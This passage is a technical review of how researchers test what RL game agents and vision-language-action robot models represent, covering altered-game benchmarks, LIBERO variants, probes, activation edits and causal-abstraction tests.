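The researchers took agents trained on the original Atari games and tested them on altered versions without retraining. They also recruited people online to play 15 games with one change each. These participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered game for 15. Some of the paper's totals are inconsistent. It reports 128, 134 and 160 participants in different places. According to an appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions,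 but the paper doesn't explain the 134. It also reports both 30 and 32 variations in the wider agent tests, and the full list contains 32.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games and did worse on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the image-based agents, lost more than 50% of its score, measured relative to random play, on 10 of the 15. One of those ten, Bowling, is doubtful. IMPALA's raw score there rose from 45 to 62 after the change, but this counts as a fall because random play's score rose more, from 63 to 90. The other image-based agents' scores generally fell further than IMPALA's.

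| Game and change | Kind of change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | State | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | State | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Boxing: player drawn in red | Renderer | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball drawn in red | Renderer | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
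| Freeway: all cars stopped | Dynamics | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | Dynamics | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | Dynamics | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The comparison with people has weaknesses. Practice may account for small gains such as the one in Space Invaders, and a control group that played the original twice would have shown how much. People also read a description of the game's goal and controls, which on the sample page for Freeway included the fact that the cars would be stationary. Still, practice and instructions can't make stopped cars harder to avoid than moving ones, so the drops in score in games like Freeway need another explanation.

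The right explanation depends on the kind of change. The Boxing and Breakout tests change only the colours, leaving the positions and rules the same. PPO's collapse shows that it couldn't recognise its own boxer, or the ball and paddle, in a new colour. It may still track them well in the usual colours, so the missing concept is "ball of any colour" rather than "ball".

Some agents in the study receive a mask that replaces each object with a plain shape. The best of these scored 96 in Boxing with either colour. But the mask removes colour before the image reaches the network, so this robustness comes from the program that finds the objects, not from anything the agent learned. Agents that use decision trees over lists of objects lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, though they too scored nothing in the altered Kangaroo.

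Failures after a change in dynamics are harder to connect to a concept. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to her baby but can also earn points by punching monkeys, and the researchers note that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. When the monkeys are removed, such an agent loses its source of points, and its score of 0 shows that it never learned to climb to the baby without them. This result reflects the behaviour the reward taught, and the network might still respond to ladders and to the baby. Freezing the opponent in Pong was more informative because two cues then corresponded to different paddle positions.

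State changes test a concept most directly, since the rules and drawing style stay as they were in training. However, the new Ms. Pac-Man maze also lowered people's scores, so it doesn't meet the study's standard for a simplification. The shifted shields do meet that standard, and IMPALA's performance drop with them was within the margin of error, unlike the DQN agent's collapse described earlier.

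In Asterix, which isn't in the table, replacing the player's character with Obelix raised IMPALA's score instead of lowering it, from 3,543 to 240,218. Random play also earned nine times as many points as before, so the change seems to have increased the points available, and the scores before and after aren't comparable.

### Agents trained alike can respond differently

Results for the same algorithm can also conflict. In the experiment on attention described earlier, DQN agents failed almost completely in Breakout when the bricks changed colour. In the human-comparison study, DQN scored 144 when every brick was red, compared with 123 normally. The two studies used different colours and different trained networks.

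Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents differ when only incidental features of their training vary, such as the random seed. A training procedure has high interventional robustness if the agents it produces act alike after a state change. For each of eight algorithms, they trained 11 agents on each of three Toybox games. One agent played the game to supply 30 states. The researchers applied dozens of changes to each state and recorded which actions the other ten agents chose. The measure is

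R = 1 − D / log₂ N

where N is the number of agents and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much a group of probability distributions differ. If every agent chooses the same action, D is 0 and R is 1. If five of the ten go left and five go right, D is 1 and R is 1 − 1/3.32, or 0.70. With only four possible actions, R can't fall below about 0.41. A value of 0.70 may therefore look like broad agreement when the agents are evenly split.

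R also mixes differences between the trained agents with randomness in each agent's choice of action. For agents that choose at random from learned probabilities, the procedure draws one action from each agent and averages R over 30 draws. Ten identical agents that each went left half the time would score about 0.72, although training had produced no differences between them.

Agents with high scores didn't necessarily act alike. After 10 million frames of Space Invaders, agents trained with DQN and with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, scored well, but the DQN agents chose different actions from one another while the Rainbow agents mostly agreed. A simpler method called VQN produced agents that agreed but played badly. Agents trained with C51, DQN and a DQN variant called DDQN began with high agreement because barely trained agents repeat the same default action. Their agreement dropped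 as they learned, then slowly recovered.

In Amidar, it seems quite possible for agents to choose different actions while following the same strategy, since two agents could avoid the same enemy by turning in opposite directions. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that agents could differ in this way but consider it implausible. R measures whether agents respond identically, so a researcher interested in a concept such as "enemy nearby" would also need to record whether each agent escaped.

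For claims about an algorithm, the sample size is the number of independently trained agents, however many games each one plays. If three out of three agents fail a test, the result is still consistent, at the 5% level, with only 37% of the algorithm's agents failing. If ten out of ten fail, that figure rises to 74%. The human-comparison study describes its three seeds as separately trained agents in one place and as evaluation seeds in another. If they are evaluation seeds, each result may describe a single network.

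### Robots that act from images and instructions

The same problems of interpretation arise with robots. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup". Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. The usual simulated benchmark, LIBERO, has four sets of tasks, and recent models succeed on well over 90% of the tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions.

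LIBERO's simulator stores the positions of the objects and the robot's joints and renders the camera images from them, so researchers can again change the state, the renderer or the pixels. They can also change the instruction separately, because the simulator's state doesn't determine it.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, and *DIVA* (2026) lists how many tasks belong to each kind. The table gives success rates for π0, OpenVLA-OFT, OpenVLA-OFT further trained on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and MCF-Proto, a model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

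| Change | Where it acts | Tasks | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object layout | State | 1,525 | 69% | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| Robot's starting pose | State | 1,550 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 66% |
| Camera position | Renderer | 1,599 | 14% | 56% | 93% | 70% |
| Lighting | Renderer | 1,142 | 85% | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| Background textures | Renderer | 1,076 | 81% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
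| Image noise | Pixels | 1,601 | 79% | 76% | 89% | 84% |
| Wording of the instruction | Instruction | 1,537 | 59% | 80% | 86% | 80% |

Only 31% of the tasks change the state, so a model's overall score mostly reflects its performance on the rest. The rows also don't show which concept is weakest. *RoboSeed* (2026), which tested another model on the same tasks, warns that the categories differ in difficulty and that comparing them doesn't establish causes.

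Models that succeed can show that a task is possible, as the benchmark agents did in Amidar. Varied training raised OpenVLA-OFT's success with new camera positions from 56% to 93%, so most of those tasks are possible for that kind of network. It didn't help with new starting poses, but *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success on those tasks for a model trained only on the standard demonstrations, so they aren't too hard either. The failures of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT therefore came mostly from those two models and don't apply to robot policies in general.

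A model can fail such a test without lacking any concept of objects or space. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* offers a different explanation for failures with new cameras and starting poses. Many models express movements in a fixed coordinate system, so the same intended grasp can require quite different numbers when the arm starts elsewhere. A model could therefore recognise the soup and the arm's position and still output the wrong movement. MCF-Proto instead uses coordinates that depend on the current scene, and its largest gains were on tests with new cameras and starting poses.

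### The object or the place?

The layout changes include adding objects unrelated to the task and moving the target. Fei and colleagues found that the success rates of five of their models fell little when extra objects appeared but much more when the target moved. They concluded that the models had memorised positions and hadn't learned what the objects were. The success rates alone don't establish this, because a robot might recognise the target in its new place but fail to reach it.

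Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence because they describe where the robot went. When they moved an object, the gripper headed for its old position. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot grasped at the empty spot, and when they put a can of soup there instead, it picked up the soup. A robot that was merely confused by an unfamiliar scene would be unlikely to make such well-executed movements towards the wrong thing. The examples are qualitative, so they don't show how often this happens. In a separate measurement, success for OpenVLA and π0 collapsed once the object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, while the newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4. On one set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

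The instruction tests check whether a model relies on the scene or on the instruction. During training, each scene usually came with the same task, so a model could infer the task from the picture and ignore the words. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) calls this a vision shortcut. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success barely changed on the object tasks and fell substantially only on the long tasks, so it did use the instruction there. They then kept the scene and asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The model's high success with reworded instructions had therefore looked like language understanding, though it was largely ignoring the instructions.

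Zhou and colleagues also include a change of task, but their formal definition changes only the condition for success, not the instruction. A robot that followed its instruction would have to fail. *APT* (2026) describes the same test as naming a different object in the instruction, which is presumably what Zhou and colleagues meant.

An average score can hide the failures that matter most here. *RageVLA* (2026) notes that OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on LIBERO-PRO but solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. If the benchmark's five kinds of change count equally, OpenVLA must average about 0.87 on the other three. *RageVLA* trains a model on scenes in which every object starts at a random position and orientation, and gives it the objects' positions as an input. The paper reports the best LIBERO-PRO results so far for this type of model. Because the model receives the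 positions separately, these results don't show that a network can learn to locate the objects from images alone.

Some newer tests record more than task success. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) measures how often the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot completes the task. This helps separate grasping failures, such as touching the right can but dropping it, from failures to follow the instruction, such as delivering the wrong can. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) makes a similar distinction and retrains two models on increasingly random scenes to see whether they follow instructions better when object positions are no longer a reliable guide.

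*RAAG* (2026) reduces the problem of artificial states by starting each test from the exact simulator state in which a trained model failed. It uses the simulator's records to sort these states by whether the target has toppled over, touches another object or lies in an unusual place. These states are on-policy for the model that failed, since it reached them through its own actions. A researcher could set a toppled can upright, change nothing else, and see whether that model now succeeds.

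## Can such tests identify a representation inside the network?

Claims about an agent often go beyond its behaviour to what its network represents, such as the ball, the tunnel or a nearby enemy. A small made-up game shows why behavioural tests alone can't settle such a claim, even if they cover every possible state.

### Three networks that play identically

The screen has two rows of five squares. A lit square in the top row marks the ball's column, b, and a lit square in the bottom row marks the paddle's column, p. The agent should move the paddle towards the ball's column and stay put when the two line up. Each of these networks outputs b − p, and the agent moves the paddle right if the result is positive and left if it is negative.

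| Network | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Two-position | b; p | Subtracts p from b |
| Difference | b − p | Copies b − p |
| Sum-and-difference | b − p; b + p | Copies b − p and ignores b + p |

All three work directly from the image. For example, a unit can compute b by multiplying each pixel in the top row by its column number and adding the results.

With the ball in column 4 and the paddle in column 2, all three networks output 2 and move right. They give the same output in all 25 states, and even on images the game can't draw, because each pixel has the same overall effect on the output in all three. Their saliency maps are identical for the same reason. But only the two-position network has a unit for the ball's column. In the difference network, the hidden unit is 2 when the ball is at 4 and the paddle at 2, and also when the ball is at 5 and the paddle at 3, so the ball's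 position can't be worked out from that unit alone.

If two states lead to different outputs, the network's activations must differ at every layer that all the information passes through. The tests therefore show that each network distinguishes a ball on the paddle's left from one on its right. They also directly support the claim that the agent acts as if it tracks the ball relative to the paddle. The claim that the network represents the ball's position needs more evidence, because it is true of the two-position network but false of the difference network.

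In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) give a general method for building such pairs when a network has two linear layers. Multiplying the hidden layer's incoming weights by any invertible matrix Q, and its outgoing weights by the inverse of Q, leaves the output unchanged for every input. If Q has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), it turns the two-position network into the sum-and-difference network. In one demonstration, they chose weights that made a network's hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task.

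They also found that neither good generalisation nor robustness to noisy inputs limits this freedom, so adding more behavioural tests would not remove it. Robustness to noise in the weights does limit it, by forcing the pattern of similarities between hidden activations to reflect the task. Trained networks may therefore vary less than the recipe allows, but a researcher has to examine their internals to find out.

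### Following a state change into the network

The simplest way to look inside the network is to change one state variable, let the game draw the new image, and record which activations change. Suppose a researcher moves the ball in Breakout 30 pixels to the right and leaves the rest of the game state alone. In a feed-forward network, the ball's move must then cause every change in the activations. But a unit that changes may encode the ball's offset from the paddle rather than its position. Moving the ball and paddle together would help, since a unit for the offset should then stay constant. A unit may also change without influencing the action, as b + p does in the sum-and-difference network.

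Witty and colleagues measured how far the activations in the last layer of their Amidar agent in altered games were from those in training. Covering segments in advance and moving the player's starting place hurt the agent most, and both produced large distances. The researchers concluded that the agent did not "recognize" these states. They added that a network could also fail by giving similar activations to states that differ in important ways.

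The distance can help distinguish these two failures. A large distance suggests that the change reached the last layer, so the agent had not simply failed to detect it. However, the distance doesn't identify the missing concept, and it depends partly on how the network encodes its input. In the made-up game, suppose one screen has the ball at 4 and the paddle at 2, and another has the ball at 5 and the paddle at 3. Their activations are about 1.4 apart in the two-position network, 2 apart in the sum-and-difference network and 0 apart in the difference network, although all three networks respond to the two screens in the same way.

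Witty and colleagues also froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps on a version of Amidar with new enemy movements. If the frozen layers already supplied useful information about the board, the agent should have learned the new version well. The agents trained with random opening moves had coped best with altered states, but they did not consistently do better here, so the two tests of a good representation gave conflicting results.

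A more specific measurement uses a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict one variable from the activations. The simulator supplies the correct value for every frame. State interventions can also remove correlations that would make a probe's accuracy misleading. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle closely follows the ball, so a probe for the ball's height could be relying on the paddle's height instead. Setting the two heights independently in both the training and test states prevents this.

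A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the probe itself may do much of the computation needed to extract it. A powerful probe could compute the ball's position from the raw pixels. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on random labels.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, and the output copies x + y + z. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit has no effect on the output.

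To test whether the network uses a representation, the researcher has to alter the activations and observe the agent's action. For example, the researcher could change the activations to encode a new ball position while leaving the game itself unchanged. If the network uses that position, the paddle should move as it would if the ball were really there. The researcher can check this by moving the ball to the same place in the simulator and comparing the two responses.

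Like pixel edits, activation edits can create patterns that no game image would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first value from the point (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The researchers found that three common editing methods pushed activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers cancel the difference. But in the researchers' purpose-built networks, an unnatural edit switched on a normally inactive pathway and still produced the behaviour the hypothesis predicted.

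An edit can also push the output towards the expected action without changing the internal state the network computes from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied this in language models in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* In two of the models, the edits that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the median natural change, and edits of natural size had little effect. They propose that an edit counts as changing an internal state only if a later computation uses the new value the way it should use that state.

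In the made-up game, with the paddle at 2, moving the ball from 1 to 4 changes the action from left to right. Fixing the output at a value of 2 has the same effect. With the paddle at 5, however, the paddle should move left to reach a ball at 4, but the fixed output still moves it right. An activation edit meant to move the ball should therefore work with the paddle in several positions.

### Cheese in a maze

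In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied how a network represents a concept from the game and how that representation affects behaviour. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

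The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two destinations. Three distances, including the one from the cheese to the square where the paths divide, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was correct 71.4% of the time. The agent's choice therefore depends partly on the maze's layout, but this doesn't show how the network makes that choice.

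A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers looked at these grids with the cheese in different places and picked out 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

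The gap between 40% and 11%, measured with replacement values from real images, is good evidence that the channels affect the action through the cheese's location. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else, since those replacements would have made no difference if the channels carried only the cheese's location. It is hard to judge whether 40% is high without knowing how often moving the real cheese would have changed the same action.

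The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to 5.5. The agent often went to the part of the maze that matched the activation's place in the grid, but this didn't work for every location. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along the path to each target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the 11 channels are not the network's only means of finding cheese, which the researchers couldn't have learned from the activation edits alone.

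Another edit used the difference between activations with and without the cheese:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

The researchers calculated the vector with the mouse at the start of the maze. Subtracting it there restores the activations for a maze without cheese, so it has the same effect as removing the cheese from the game. The informative test is at other squares, where subtracting the vector no longer restores those activations exactly. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the dividing square. A vector from one maze could also work in another.

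Adding the vector, however, did not make the agent more likely to seek the cheese, so the vector doesn't act as a general control on how much the agent "wants" cheese. The results fit a narrower description, in which subtracting the vector removes a signal that the cheese is at a particular place, and adding it has no effect because that signal is already present.

### Plans in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, pushing four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The agent's input is an 8-by-8-by-7 array of symbols that gives the contents of each square, rather than pixels. The study therefore shows how to combine probes with edits but doesn't test whether an agent can extract these concepts from an image.

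The researchers probed for two concepts at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be one of the four directions or "never". Both concern the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers took the labels from the rest of the game and could not set them directly in the simulator.

The agent's memory has three layers, each with a grid of activations that matches the board and holds 32 numbers per square. Simple probes that read only one square's 32 numbers predicted both concepts far better than probes given the raw symbols. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a game, the predictions became more accurate, as would be expected if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

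To test whether these activations guide the agent, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also edited the first square of the long route by adding a direction that pointed along that route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size. Each figure is an average over five probes or five random vectors.

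| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often in most conditions, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their results also varied widely. For the agent's own route in layer 3, the standard deviation was 38 percentage points, so at least one random vector must have done far better than the average. The box edits in layer 3 are the most convincing, because a trained probe succeeded 80.6% of the time there and random vectors hardly ever did. Each set of 200 levels consists of 25 designs in eight orientations, so the effective sample is smaller than 200.

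The researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, so the edits might have blocked individual moves without changing a plan. But in their examples, the probes read out a different route after an edit, which is some evidence that the plan changed. These examples meet Shih and colleagues' criterion because later computation builds on the edited value, though a count over all the levels would be stronger evidence.

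Similar edits can steer a robot that does use camera images. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used probes to edit the activations of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the models tested on LIBERO. In one example, the gripper was 11.8 centimetres from a white mug after 2.4 seconds without an edit, 9 centimetres away with an edit towards the mug, and 20 centimetres away with an edit in the opposite direction. An edit towards a yellow-and-white mug instead moved the gripper's path closer to that mug, but the robot still tried to reach the white one.

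### Swapping activations between two games

These edits test whether behaviour shifts in the expected direction. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, which requires the network and a simple model of the concepts to respond in the same way to matching interventions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes this as reaching the same outcome whether one changes the network and then translates the result into concepts, or translates first and then makes the corresponding change in the concept model.

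Geiger and colleagues test this with an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. Their example is again a network that adds x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at a location called L₁, and then adds z. The test works like this:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at L₁. According to the hypothesis, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
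3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at L₁ with the saved ones.
4. Compare the output with the prediction of the concept model, 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use L₁, and an output of 15 would suggest that L₁ already holds the total. If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs to swap, so researchers usually test a sample. They report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the concept model's.

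The same test can distinguish the paddle networks. In one game, the ball is at 1 and the paddle is at 2. In a second game, the ball is at 4 and the paddle is at 5. The correct move in both is left. Combining the second game's ball position with the first game's paddle position puts the ball at 4 and the paddle at 2, so the correct move becomes right. In the two-position network, copying the unit for b from the second game into the first gives 4 − 2 = 2, so the paddle moves right as predicted. In the difference network, the only hidden unit is −1 in both games, so copying it changes nothing and the paddle still moves left.

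For the sum-and-difference network, the answer depends on what counts as a location. Copying either unit alone leaves the action at left. But *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines distributed interchange interventions, which can target a variable spread across several units. The researcher can calculate b as half the sum of the two units and p as half their difference, (b + p) − (b − p), then swap only b and convert back to unit values. The units become 2 and 6, and the paddle moves right. This works for every pair of games, so the network passes with perfect accuracy.

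That perfect score doesn't mean that the network combines a separate ball position with a separate paddle position. The sum-and-difference network is the difference network with an extra unit that the output ignores. The extra unit lets the researcher recover b and p, but the researcher's conversion subtracts p from b when it writes the new value of b − p.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any network fits almost any algorithm if the conversion can be any reversible function, however complicated. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different hidden activations and that the hidden layers can produce every output. With flexible conversions, they also reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

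Restricting the conversion to linear functions avoids the general result but not the problem with the sum-and-difference network. It also assumes that networks store concepts linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have clearly non-linear representations, but nobody had yet found one playing this causal role in a pretrained large language model. A linear restriction is therefore a reasonable default for large models, but a failed linear test doesn't prove that a concept is absent.

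Even without elaborate conversions, more than one explanation can pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a tiny network to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It had two hidden layers of three units, few enough to check every group of units. They tried two incompatible algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several places. They suggest that an explanation might still be worth having, even if it isn't the only one, if it lets people predict and control the network.

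The test can still reject hypotheses when the possible locations are limited. Geiger and colleagues used it on two language networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network with 88% accuracy partly matched their model of the reasoning, and the one with 46% accuracy did not. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network is a useful control, since a good match there must come from the conversion. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler conversions were enough as training progressed, so the complexity a match requires may itself be evidence.

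### Readable but mixed

Variables can be easy to read from a network even if the network doesn't store each one in a separate place. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) measured these two properties separately in world models that turn images into a short list of numbers and predict how the list will change after an action. These models don't choose actions, so the results concern what training on images can produce and don't describe a game-playing policy.

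To measure how much information the list contained about the state, the researchers trained a non-linear decoder to recover the true state from the whole list. They scored it with R², the share of the variation in the state that the decoder's predictions account for. To measure separation, they matched each number in the list with one state variable, using the best overall pairing, and averaged the strength of the rank correlations. This average is 1 if each number always rises, or always falls, as its variable rises.

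In the OGB environment, the PLDM model had an R² of 0.989, so a decoder could recover almost the entire state from its representation. Its separation score was only 0.485, because individual numbers in the representation did not correspond to individual variables. A simple example is a pair of hidden units that hold b − p and b + p, where b is the ball's position and p is the paddle's. Together they determine both positions exactly, for an R² of 1, but each has a correlation of only about 0.7 with either position.

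A low separation score can arise in two ways. The variables may lie along separate directions that run across several numbers, as in the sum-and-difference network, where a linear conversion recovers them. Or they may be encoded in a way that only a non-linear decoder can recover. Neither the separation score nor R² from a non-linear decoder can distinguish these cases, but comparing that R² with R² from a linear decoder would help.

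Liu and colleagues prove that a world model can separate the variables if different actions change the state in sufficiently varied ways. In simulations, the separation score of their own model rose from 0.857 with five kinds of action to 0.959 with fifty. The proof concerns training, but mixing also matters when a researcher edits a trained network. If one activation depends on both the ball and the paddle, changing it to shift the ball's represented position will also shift the paddle's, so the edit is a fat-hand intervention inside the network. To check for this, a researcher can train probes for several objects, edit the activations assigned to one of them, and see whether the readings for the others stay the same in a later layer.
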